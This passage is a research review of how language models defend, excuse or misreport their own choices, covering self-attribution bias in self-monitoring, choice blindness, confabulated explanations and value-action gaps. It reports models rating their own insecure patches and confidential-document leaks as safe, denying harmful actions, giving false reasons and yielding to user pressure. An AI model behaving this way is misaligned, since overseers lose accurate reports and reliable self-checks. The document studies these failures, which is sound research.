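Without opposing advice, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city. Psychologists call this a choice-supportive bias.

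Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was just copying its earlier answer without processing the question again. They gave it the much easier task of picking the even number from a pair, and in some trials replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5 percent of these wrong answers but only 8.8 percent of its own, so it was not just copying.

The bias disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. This is good evidence for something like self-justification, because only the answer's supposed source had changed. A careful reasoner would trust the other model's answer more, since it is a second opinion. Gemma's own first answer adds almost no evidence because it came from the same weights as its second.

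Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency. But a model could also have learned it from ordinary writing, where people who have said "my answer is b" usually repeat it unless something new comes up. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

### When an outside source disagrees

Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues measured this by comparing its confidence with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a model has confidence c in its answer, and an adviser who is right with probability r picks the other option. The model's new confidence in its first answer should be

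c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r]

For example, if c is 0.8 and r is 0.7, confidence should fall from 0.80 to 0.63, and the model should keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under the formula. In this example, a drop that large would lower confidence to about 0.37, and the model would switch answers. When the advice agreed with Gemma's answer, Gemma's confidence changed by nearly the right amount, 1.1 times the change given by the formula.

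An adviser with 50 percent accuracy is no better than a coin flip and should have no influence. But when Gemma's initial confidence was below about 0.77, it abandoned its first answer, which was hidden from it, more than half the time after such an adviser disagreed. GPT-4o also overreacted to opposing advice and was reluctant to change answers it could see. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the overreaction may come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards replies people like and may teach models to defer to others.

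Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, use the term "cognitive dissonance" for this kind of contradiction by an outside source. They asked four models to rate their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Each model then wrote a statement contradicting its own position. The researchers showed the model this statement and attributed it to sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, with evidence ranging from a small pilot study to a large randomized trial.

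Qi and Lerman divided each model's shift towards the opposing statement by the strength of the source times the strength of the evidence, each scored from 1 to 4. A two-point shift therefore counts as 2 with the weakest source and evidence, but only 0.125 with the strongest. On clearly false claims, the average ranged from 0.02 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.26 for Llama 3.3 70B, a range they describe as near zero. The models shifted more on claims that were exaggerated or allowed no exceptions. However, Llama's average for false claims was higher than Qwen's for either of the other kinds (0.17 and 0.14), so "near zero" understates Llama's shift.

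A model that moves towards the World Health Organization's position may just be weighing evidence. Nobody asked these models to explain anything they had done, so the results are about persuasion and provide little evidence of how a model handles a conflict between its words and its actions.

### Rating an action in a fresh context or in the model's own turn

Coding agents often review their own work before a person sees it, and some safety systems have an agent judge whether its next step is too risky. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are too lenient when they judge their own work and actions. It reports testing ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

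The researchers used three formats to ask a model to rate an action. In the fresh-context format, they put the action in a user turn of a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, the action was in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asked the model to rate it. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and the rating in a single reply. The main tests covered coding and computer use.

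| Setting | The action | What the model judged |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | A patch for a real software bug | How correct it was |
| Code risk | A patch with a security flaw that a planted comment had asked for | How risky it was, or whether to approve it |
| Computer use | A step in one of 200 prepared situations, such as a phishing email | How risky it was |
| Email agent | Forwarding confidential documents to outsiders | How risky it was |

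Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation. All the models tested showed this self-attribution bias, though not in every setting.

In the correctness test, software tests determined which patches worked. The researchers then measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

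When GPT-5 rated its own code in a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and to 0.89 in the same-turn format, where GPT-5 rated its code immediately after writing it. GPT-5 therefore ranked about 1 in 100 pairs of patches wrongly in a fresh context and about 11 in 100 in the same-turn format.

Most of the decline came from patches that failed the tests, because GPT-5 raised its ratings of these more than of working ones. Yet it recognized its own mistakes almost perfectly in a fresh context. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the same two lenient formats, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. The formats alone therefore can't explain the decline, and it seems to matter that GPT-5 wrote the code itself.

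In one of the security tests, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared in its own turn. In the email test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared in its own turn. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

Khullar and colleagues also presented insecure patches in a fresh context and changed only whether they told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention an author. The average ratings usually differed by less than half a point out of ten. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before rating did not consistently reduce the bias.

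This seems to conflict with Gemma's behavior, since a statement about who had given the answer removed Gemma's bias. Perhaps a label can weaken a model's bias toward its own answer but cannot create a similar bias toward text a user supplies. The tasks and models also differed, and nobody appears to have tested both kinds of label in one experiment.

In the computer-use tests, the researchers had prepared the 200 situations in advance, so the models had not produced the actions themselves. The models still rated some actions more leniently when those actions appeared in their own turn. Position in the conversation can therefore affect a model's judgment without real authorship, as it may have done in the GPT-4o essay study.

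Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to the way people stick to failing plans they have started. But the experiments measured ratings, not discomfort.

### Showing a model its record in a new session

If a model says it would never open private files and later opens some, the easiest way to confront it is to paste the records of what it said and what it did into a new chat and tell the model that they are its own. This is almost the same as Khullar's fresh context, in which the label "you wrote this" made little difference, so the model would probably judge the act about as severely as if another system had done it.

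That makes a new session good for getting an accurate assessment but poor for testing whether a model defends itself. When a model criticizes its earlier choices in a new session, it is closer to reviewing someone else's conduct than to confessing. In Aronson's hypocrisy experiments, people had to recognize the failures as their own, and a user turn that labels the choices as the model's may not have a comparable effect.

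If the user instead asks in the original session, the agent's actions are still in its own turns, and it will probably judge them more leniently. The same model could therefore condemn an act in one session and excuse it in another, with no change to its weights. A researcher can also load the old transcript into a new session with the agent's actions back in the assistant turns. Khullar did this with stored patches in the previous-turn format, and the bias returned.

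Khullar and colleagues did not test these predictions. Their models rated single actions in short conversations and never had to compare an action with an earlier promise. A lenient model might play down opening the files or reinterpret the promise so that it doesn't cover them.

Some models also denied that they had taken a harmful action, or substituted a safer one. The researchers left these cases out because they could not compare the ratings. The published figures therefore omit these responses, although denial is among those that someone confronting a model would most want to know about.

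### Choice blindness in people

People can also defend a choice they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then showed participants the chosen face again and asked why they had chosen it. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes how the researchers secretly swapped the photographs on some trials, so participants had to justify choosing the face they had rejected.

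Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, many explained in detail why they preferred a face they had turned down moments earlier. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, researchers found no significant difference between these explanations and explanations of real choices in how certain, specific or emotional they were.

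The explanations are examples of confabulation, in which a person sincerely gives a reason that did not cause the act. The method also works outside the laboratory. *Magic on the Menu* describes a version in which supermarket customers tasted two jams or teas, picked one and then tasted what they thought was the same one again. Each jar held both samples, one at each end, and the experimenters had turned the jars upside down, so the customers were tasting the one they had rejected.

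People notice more swaps when the choice concerns their own principles. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites an experiment in which participants detected between a third and half of the changes to their answers on moral questions. Other experiments found that false feedback can change what people want, even though they notice no contradiction to resolve. Participants later preferred faces they wrongly believed they had chosen, and some changed their voting intentions after defending political answers that the experimenters had reversed.

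Wu repeated the procedure with 50 people who compared pairs of chatbot replies, a common way of collecting data to train models. After four of the 20 comparisons, the next page showed the rejected reply under a heading that labeled it as the participant's choice. Participants objected to only 9 percent of the swaps.

One participant had chosen a reply explaining why the planet Venus is associated with Lucifer. After the swap, the participant praised the other reply for being "specific and accurate", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. Other justifications still matched the original choice, which suggests that some people remembered it without realizing the text had changed. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had not objected to any of the swaps described them, so some participants may have stayed silent out of politeness or indifference.

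### Telling models that they chose the other reply

Wu then tested fifteen language models on 200 pairs of replies. Each model picked the better reply and gave its reasons. In the next turn, the user calmly thanked the model for preferring the other reply and asked what made it stronger. The model's real choice and reasons were still in the context window.

Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 percent of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33.0 percent. In one pilot trial, DeepSeek-V3 originally chose reply B and called reply A unhelpful and repetitive. After the user told the model that it had preferred A, it praised A as focused and clear and criticized B.

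The models still had their original answers in the text, while the human participants had to rely on memory, so the high detection rates do not mean that most models monitor themselves better than people do. Wu made detection harder by repeating the test and asking for only a letter in the first turn, without reasons. Acceptance of the false claims rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six still detected nearly every false claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent.

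Wu concludes that some models were only matching text. This is plausible, but DeepSeek-R1 had the information it needed, since even the single letter showed that the user was wrong. A model may be less likely to continue with a defense of A after a paragraph in favor of B than after a single letter. The user had also asked what made A stronger, and a model that lists A's strengths may be answering that question without having any false record of its own choice.

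Wu also had the user openly press the models to change their choice. The user correctly stated which reply the model had chosen, said the other was much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Among the thirteen models that received the correct version of this test, the median rate of accepting the suggestion was 91.4 percent. Most models that had corrected a false claim about their choice gave up the choice itself as soon as the user disagreed with it.

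This combination suggests that the corrections came from retrieval, not self-justification. A model justifying its earlier choice should have resisted the pressure at least some of the time. Compliance explains the reversal better, although it may not always be a fault. Choosing the better of two chatbot replies is partly a matter of taste, and the user's taste is a reasonable guide. It would be more serious for a model to give in about whether a patch is safe.

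Changing a single word in a model's own output is even less likely to produce a correction. In a test of 19 models reported in *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers replaced a word the model had written. At most 1.3 percent of any model's replies stated that someone had substituted a word. Some replies instead attributed the word to a typo or to the model's own playful choice. In every model, the following text became less predictable after the swap, so the change affected the model's calculations even when the reply did not identify it.

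### Explanations written after the choice

A model can report its choice correctly and still give the wrong reason for it. When a user asks why, the model produces the explanation in a new calculation from text that already includes the choice. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that this calculation need not use whatever led to the choice.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested a case in which models had no earlier choice to report. Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". A model's internal state at that point depends only on the text so far, which was the same every time, so no run could have contained a secret choice that the others lacked. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

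The models reported a choice very reliably once it was in the text. When the prompt gave the secret choice as number 8, they assigned that option about 99.9 percent of the probability. When Shkolnikov let a model pick at random and added the pick to the transcript, the model's later answers matched that pick about 99 percent of the time.

When the model had picked a number at random, it still gave a reason for choosing it. When the prompt had supplied both a choice and a reason, such as that the number was even, the model repeated that reason. A reader could not tell from the wording whether the model had made up the reason or taken it from the prompt.

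This experiment shows that a model can give a fluent reason that did not cause its choice, but it does not show that models' explanations are usually false. The instructions and facts that agents act on are often still in the context window when they are asked to explain a choice. An agent that opened private files because its task required a password might later identify that reason correctly, even if it constructed the explanation only when asked.

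Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether models' reasons were connected to their choices. Six small models each answered questions by picking from several short profiles, then named one they had rejected and what was missing from it. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B said it had rejected the film *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010 and asked again in a new conversation. Llama then chose that film. With an unrelated sentence of similar length instead, Llama kept its original answer.

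Most choices did not change. In the main run of about 380 questions, only the missing fact moved the choice to the rival in 25 cases, and only the unrelated sentence did so in 7. The odds ratio was 3.57, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.54 to 8.26. With three other models, the counts were 10 and 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Where Rastogi added a sentence also mattered. In a version with six profiles, the same unrelated sentence was added either to the rejected rival or to a profile the model had not mentioned. In 36 cases, the model switched to the altered profile only when it was the rival, and in nine, only when it was the unmentioned one. Part of the apparent sensitivity to a stated reason may therefore be sensitivity to any change in the strongest rival. The added facts also read more naturally than the unrelated sentences, which could have made them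 more persuasive.

Rastogi found clearer evidence of unreliable explanations before he changed anything. In about 32 percent of cases where a model named a specific missing fact, the profile already contained it, so the stated reason was verifiably false. For the other cases, Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original choice.

If a model's explanation omits something that influenced its choice, the model may have ignored that influence when it produced the explanation, or used it without mentioning it. More transcripts would not distinguish these two cases, and *What Would Falsify It?* argues that researchers have to examine the model's internal calculations to do so.

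Asking a model for its reasons can also change what it chooses. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports an experiment on affordable housing in which asking three models for their reasons before their answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of the main choices. If someone asks a model to explain its inconsistency, what the model does next may therefore reflect the question as well as the inconsistency.

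## What changes when a model is given its own stated values

When a model's choices contradict its stated values, an obvious remedy is to remind it of those values before it chooses. Researchers have put models' own value rankings into their prompts, had models reason about values before replying, and corrected replies that conflicted with those values. Others have retrained models on their statements, their choices or their explanations for those choices. Most of these interventions resemble only half of Aronson's hypocrisy procedure, because they show the model a principle but not the times it broke that principle.

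### How often words and choices disagree

*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) compared 12 models' answers to 1,225 pairs of questions. The first question in each pair asks for an opinion, a value or a piece of textbook economics, and the second asks for a choice in a concrete situation. For example, one pair asks whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate, then asks the model, as a summer camp counselor, to choose between an obstacle course that tests each child individually and a team challenge. A model contradicts itself if it recommends cooperation and then picks the obstacle course.

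Random answers would match in half the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's answers matched in 76 percent, GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 66 percent and Llama-2-7B-Chat's in 49 percent. These models are old, so the figures are better evidence that the gap exists than of its current size.

A model's answers can mismatch because it has no firm preference, rather than because it states one value and acts on another. For example, if a model gives cooperation a probability of 52 percent in the first question and 48 percent in the second, its answers disagree even though it was almost indifferent both times. Xu and colleagues therefore also calculated a score from the probabilities. A pair like this one scores close to 1, and a pair scores close to 0 only if the model confidently gives opposite answers. Four of the five models without chat training scored 0.96 or 0.97, while the chat-trained versions of all five scored between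 0.56 and 0.82.

Chat training made the contradictions firmer but not generally more common. The share of matching answers rose in three of the five models after chat training and fell clearly in only one. Xu and colleagues conclude that chat training makes the inconsistency worse, but it also tends to make a model more confident, and a mismatch lowers the probability score more when the model is confident.

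*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) reports a larger test called ValueActionLens. It covers 56 human values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 scenarios that each combine a country with a topic such as work or religion. In each scenario, a model rated its agreement with each value and separately chose between two actions, one that expressed the value and one that rejected it. The seven models' ratings and choices disagreed in 14 to 19 percent of the 7,392 cases.

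Shen and colleagues' main score makes the gap look much larger. They use the F1 score, which depends on the cases where a model rejects a value. If B is the number of cases in which it rejects the value in both tasks, and M is the number of mismatches, then

F1 = 2B / (2B + M)

Models reject few of these values, so B is small and a modest number of mismatches lowers the score sharply.

| Model | Mismatches | Endorsed the value, chose against it | Rejected the value, chose in favor | F1, average of 12 countries |
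|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.5% | 415 | 729 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | 903 | 203 | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.2% | 36 | 1,385 | 0.18 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's F1 is less than a third of GPT-4o-mini's, but its mismatch rate was only about four percentage points higher. The models differed more in the direction of their mismatches than in the number. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly endorsed a value and then chose against it, which is closer to ordinary hypocrisy, while GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always did the reverse.

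Some of the mismatches may come from the test itself. In a scenario about work in India, one model rejected social power but then chose an action that involved making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and enforcing deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as pursuing social power, but ordinary managers do the same things. A language model wrote the actions, and when Shen and colleagues asked people from the relevant cultures to check 90 of them, they judged 88 percent correct. Faulty actions could therefore account for part of a gap of 14 to 19 percent.

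In both tests, the "action" is a choice between two written options. *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict* (Chen, Yu and Hu, 2026) gave models questionnaires about privacy, helping others and sharing personal data in a single session, with earlier answers kept in the context window. Models differed widely in whether their attitudes predicted their acceptance of data sharing, which was also measured by questionnaire. Most evidence on the say-do gap comes from written scenarios like these. It shows that models apply their stated values unevenly, but it does not measure the difference between what models say in chat and what they do as agents, because none of these models opened a file or sent a message.

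### How the answer "depends" changes the gap

When asked whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, a person might reasonably reply that it depends. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the measured gap changes when models can give that answer.

The study used 24 models and 16 values that earlier researchers had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. For the stated ranking, each model compared the values two at a time. For the revealed ranking, it chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. The researchers counted these choices as wins and losses for the values involved, then ranked the values with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

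To compare the two rankings, they used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With 16 values, the denominator is 4,080. If a model's choices swap only its top two values, Σd² is 2 and ρ is still 0.997. A value that falls from 1st to 11th adds 100 to the sum on its own, so a few large displacements lower ρ far more than many small ones.

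When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose between values in every comparison, its stated ranking had a correlation of about 0.2 with the ranking implied by its choices in dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues then let it answer "equal preference" or "depends" when it compared values in the abstract, and left those answers out of the stated ranking. The correlation rose to about 0.7, and the typical (root-mean-square) difference between a value's two positions fell from almost six places to between three and four. The model still had to choose an action in every dilemma, so the gap shrank only because the stated ranking no longer included comparisons in which the model showed no clear preference.

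Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, however, lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models, because they gave so many neutral answers that few choices remained to rank. Some versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model were neutral in nearly every dilemma. A model with a low correlation here may have declined to rank its values rather than acted against them.

The same model can therefore appear fairly consistent or very inconsistent depending on the permitted answers. The permitted answers also affect whether anyone could confront the model with a contradiction, because an answer of "depends" sets no standard that its later choices could clearly break. In the human experiments, hypocrisy induction likewise worked poorly when the first step left the standard of behavior vague.

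### Putting the ranking into the system prompt

Mahajan and colleagues next put each model's stated ranking in its system prompt and presented the dilemmas again. If models contradict their values because those values are missing from the context window when they choose, this should bring the two rankings closer together.

Giving models their own stated values did not reliably raise the correlation. It rose modestly in a few models, including Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, but fell in many others, and did so consistently in the Claude models. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that a list of values is often too weak to override a model's existing tendencies and may even interfere with its decisions.

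Shorter lists seem to work better. Mahajan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Andy Liu and others, *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, in which system prompts improved alignment by about 23 percent with a set of three values but by only about 4 percent with six. Three values make three pairs, six make 15 and sixteen make 120, so a model given a long ranking has many more relationships to apply. The sets also contained different values, so length may not be the only reason for the difference.

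A ranking of values also leaves many specific choices undecided. Ranking truthfulness above privacy, for example, does not settle whether a small lie is worse than exposing someone's medical records. The ranking also does not show how to weigh one important value against three lesser ones. A model could use its ranking carefully and still make choices that imply a different order.

The prompt leaves out the more important step in a test of dissonance, which is pointing out the contradiction. It states the model's priorities but does not list the dilemmas in which the model chose against them. A reminder of principles might have done little for people either, since advocacy alone had no significant effect in Priolo's meta-analysis. The result does not show how a model would respond to a list of its lapses.

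### Reasoning about values before replying

Xu and colleagues tested whether models follow their values more closely when they think about them first. They asked models to write down the belief behind a choice before making it. The share of matching pairs rose by three or four percentage points in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral-7B-Instruct, but fell by six points in ChatGLM3-6B and one in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The models sometimes gave sensible reasons for a choice that still contradicted their earlier answer.

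Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, studied written advice instead of multiple-choice answers. Their test, VALDI, contains 4,941 dilemmas from people seeking guidance. For each one, a model first rated whether advice to this person should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten broad values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. In separate tasks, it wrote the advice both directly ("fast") and after four steps of reasoning ("slow"). A judge built from two OpenAI models then identified which values the advice supported or opposed.

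The researchers measured how well the advice matched the ratings by averaging the F1 scores for the three labels. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Agreement with stated values (500 dilemmas) | Fast | Slow | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

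Reasoning lowered agreement in three of the four models and raised it slightly in Gemini 3 Flash. All four differences were statistically significant, but none was large. Rakshit and colleagues also measured the gap between GPT-4o's advice and its ratings across the full set of dilemmas. Reasoning barely changed this gap, which was 3.4 steps per dilemma without reasoning and 3.6 with it, out of a possible 20. One step is the distance from "encourage" to neutral.

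Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", because the model appears to reason from principles that its reply does not follow. GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement or stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. It more often kept security and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). The researchers suspect that later training favors socially acceptable replies.

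Some of this gap may reflect selectivity rather than inconsistency, because a reply that does not mention a value is scored as neutral on it. If GPT-4o rates achievement as worth encouraging and then advises someone to rest after an illness without mentioning achievement, the score falls. Yet good advice often focuses on the one or two considerations that matter most.

The slow condition also did not show the model its own ratings. The prompt defined all ten values and let the model choose which to discuss, so the model could reason about values in general without noticing any conflict with its earlier answers. In a hypocrisy experiment, by contrast, people have both their own position and their own lapses in mind.

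### Correcting the reply afterwards

Rakshit and colleagues then built a system, VIVALDI, that does look for such conflicts. One component extracts the values in a text, and another compares them with the model's stated ratings and lists any value that is missing, overstated or contradicted. A third component turns the list into instructions, and a fourth rewrites the text to follow them. The researchers applied this process to the reasoning, the final reply or both, with a limit of one or two rounds of rewriting.

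| GPT-4o, 500 dilemmas | Agreement (higher is better) | Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast reply | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Slow reply | 0.432 | 0.175 |
| Reasoning corrected, two rounds | 0.444 | 0.166 |
| Reply corrected, two rounds | 0.577 | 0.108 |
| Both corrected, two rounds | 0.521 | 0.145 |

Correcting the reply worked much better than correcting the reasoning. Even when the reasoning matched the stated values more closely, the advice often did not.

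The comparison is biased toward the corrected replies because the same judging method guided the rewriting and scored the result. The system kept a rewritten reply only if its score was at least as good as before, so a higher final score was almost guaranteed. Rakshit and colleagues therefore also showed people unlabeled pairs of replies and asked which better matched the stated values. Excluding ties, people preferred the corrected reply to the fast one in 65 to 68 percent of cases. They preferred replies written from corrected reasoning to ordinary slow replies in 57 to 60 percent, and replies with both corrections in 71 to 72 percent.

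These percentages support correcting the reply, though each comes from at most 60 comparisons. The result for corrected reasoning could easily be due to chance. The combined method had the highest preference rate, but people compared it with the slow replies, which had scored worse than the fast ones.

VIVALDI is closer to hypocrisy induction than a value ranking is, because it identifies particular failures. But it also specifies how to repair them, whereas a person in Aronson's experiments had to decide what to do about a lapse and could have made an excuse. The rewriting component is told to remove the mismatch, so its success shows that it can follow instructions. The system also corrects one reply at a time, so the same kind of mismatch will appear in GPT-4o's next conversation unless the system corrects that one too.

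This kind of correction is also less useful for an agent. A developer can hold back a written reply until another program has checked it, but a deleted file or a sent email is harder to undo, so the check would have to happen before each action.

### An agent that moves into walls

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied a model acting in a very simple world. The agent, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At each step, it reads a text picture of the grid, reasons, and chooses left, right, up or down. A program then carries out the move. The researchers analyzed 200 attempts, totaling 3,194 moves.

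"Belief" here means information about the grid, such as where the agent is and whether it has the key, not a moral principle. Okcu and colleagues estimated these beliefs with probes of the model's internal activity. They inferred how much the agent valued each position from the moves it made. The belief-action gap, R, is then the expected value lost by not taking the best move under those beliefs:

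R = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the move it made)

Suppose a probe gives an 80 percent chance that the agent is in cell A and a 20 percent chance that it is in cell B. Moving up is worth 10 in A and 0 in B, so its expected value is 8. Moving left is worth 4 in A and 6 in B, so its expected value is 4.4. An agent that moves left has a gap of 3.6. The researchers measure the uncertainty about its position separately.

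The average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to choose immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The tasks differ, which may explain the apparent contradiction with the VALDI result. Finding a route through a grid takes several steps that an agent can work out by reasoning, while a request for advice on a personal dilemma has no single correct answer.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Okcu and colleagues inferred the agent's preferences separately for moves made with and without reasoning. These preferences correctly predicted 45 percent of new moves made after reasoning and 29 percent of those made without it, compared with 25 percent for guessing. If the inferred preferences fit the agent badly, its moves will look inconsistent even when they match its actual preferences, which may explain some of the larger gap before reasoning.

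Three moves in which the agent walked into a wall are more direct examples. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-20b about the same grid, it correctly reported each time that the direction it had chosen was blocked. These are only three cases, and the model answered the questions in separate calculations, so it may have worked out something that it had not used when it moved. Still, they show that a model can have all the information it needs in its context window, report it correctly when asked, and act against it.

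Okcu and colleagues also tested what text could change the agent's choice. They stopped it partway through its reasoning and added a sentence asserting that its second choice was the correct move. If the agent had given its eventual move a probability below 70 percent, it switched every time. If the probability was 95 percent or higher, the agent still switched in 62.5 percent of cases. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6 percent of cases.

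The sentence had far more influence than the value rankings did in Mahajan's experiment, probably because it named a particular move, while a model given a ranking has to work out what its values require. Position may matter too, because the sentence appeared inside the agent's own reasoning, and models tend to favor text in their own turn. The two tasks are too different to separate these explanations, but both explanations suggest that a general statement of principles in a system prompt is a weak way to influence an action.

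The inserted sentence resembles an instruction more than a reminder of hypocrisy, because it specified what to do without mentioning anything the agent had done. The agent also could not have remembered its failures, because at each step it received only the current grid and whether it held the key. After walking into a wall, it would see almost the same text again.

### Training only the words or only the deeds

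Training makes a model's stated values and choices consistent for longer than prompting does. It would also take less work if training the model on one changed the other.

Xu and colleagues tested this on their questions about opinions and nonethical values, which have no correct answers. They trained some models to reverse their stated beliefs and others to reverse their choices in the concrete situations, then tested each model on the kind of answer it had not been trained to reverse. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, and direct preference optimization, which trains it to favor one answer over another.

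The models readily changed the answers they were trained on, but their answers to related questions they weren't trained on changed much less, and a substantial share of these moved in the wrong direction. For example, a model trained to recommend competition for children might still plan the team challenge at a summer camp instead of the obstacle course, or might switch from the obstacle course to the team challenge. The beliefs that changed earliest in training were the most likely to carry over to the untrained questions.

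Xu and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that the knowledge behind a model's words and the knowledge behind its deeds are not in a "unified space". Their results fit that hypothesis but do not establish it, because they measured the model's answers and not its internal activity. Training on short multiple-choice questions might also teach a model little beyond how to answer such questions.

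The researchers compared three kinds of training data and found that more varied data helped. One repeated each question four times, another used four paraphrases, and the third used four sets of new matching questions written by a larger model.

| Matching answers | Before training | Repeated | Paraphrased | New matching questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 66% | 71% | 74% | 86% |
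| ChatGLM3-6B | 54% | 62% | 64% | 69% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 49% | 53% | 55% | 63% |

The results show that changing a model's statements is a poor way to change its choices, but they don't show that broader training would fail. Three small, old models all improved most with the new questions, and Mistral scored 15 points higher with them than with simple repetition. Xu and colleagues go further than these figures can support when they conclude that more data cannot solve the underlying problem and that a solution may require a different model architecture.

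In hypocrisy experiments, a person who has publicly defended condom use has a reason to bring their behavior into line with the speech. The models had no comparable reason to make their answers consistent, because the training rewarded a new answer to one question and never presented it together with the conflicting answer to the other. They could therefore satisfy the training completely without resolving the contradiction.

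### Training models to explain what they do

Developers can also train a model to explain its behavior, but that behavior may change during training and leave the explanations outdated. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that the explanations can stay accurate as the behavior changes.

Most of their experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. In one task, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, recorded whether removing it changed the model's answer, and then trained the model to predict this effect. Suppose the model originally answers A with the hint and B without it. The correct explanation is that removing the hint would change its answer to B. But during training, the model's behavior shifts so that it answers B in both cases. The training example still gives the old explanation, which is now false.

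When the old and new behavior required different explanations, as in this case, the trained model described its new behavior 79 percent of the time. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. The rate was 82 percent for moral judgments of Reddit stories, where the researchers varied whether the model saw a story as the user's own, and 63 percent for refusals, where they varied the role the user claimed to have.

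The effect depended on a second training goal that penalized the model for departing from its original behavior. Without this penalty, the behavior changed much more, and the explanations described the original behavior better than the new behavior. Further tests suggested that the training explanations must stay mostly true of the model as it changes. When the researchers deliberately made some of them false, the effect appeared only if about 70 percent or more were correct at each step.

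The explanations also tracked changes in the model's behavior caused by other training. In one test, the researchers added warm, empathetic conversations to the training, which tend to make a model agree with users more. In another, they trained the model to answer nonsense questions without giving it any explanations for them. It later predicted correctly how a hint would affect its answers to those questions 90.5 percent of the time. A version trained to explain itself but not trained on the nonsense questions did no better than chance.

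There is some evidence that these explanations come from the same processes as the behavior. Guo and colleagues copied internal activity from one prompt into another and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This makes the explanations more credible than the reasons Shkolnikov's models gave for choosing a random number. Guo's explanations are also much narrower, because the model only has to predict what it would answer if one part of the prompt were missing, not explain why it broke a principle.

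In the study, the model's explanations came to match its behavior. The penalty was meant to keep the behavior from changing, so the experiment could not show whether a model that accurately describes a fault becomes less likely to repeat it. A model might correctly report that it follows misleading hints and still follow them.

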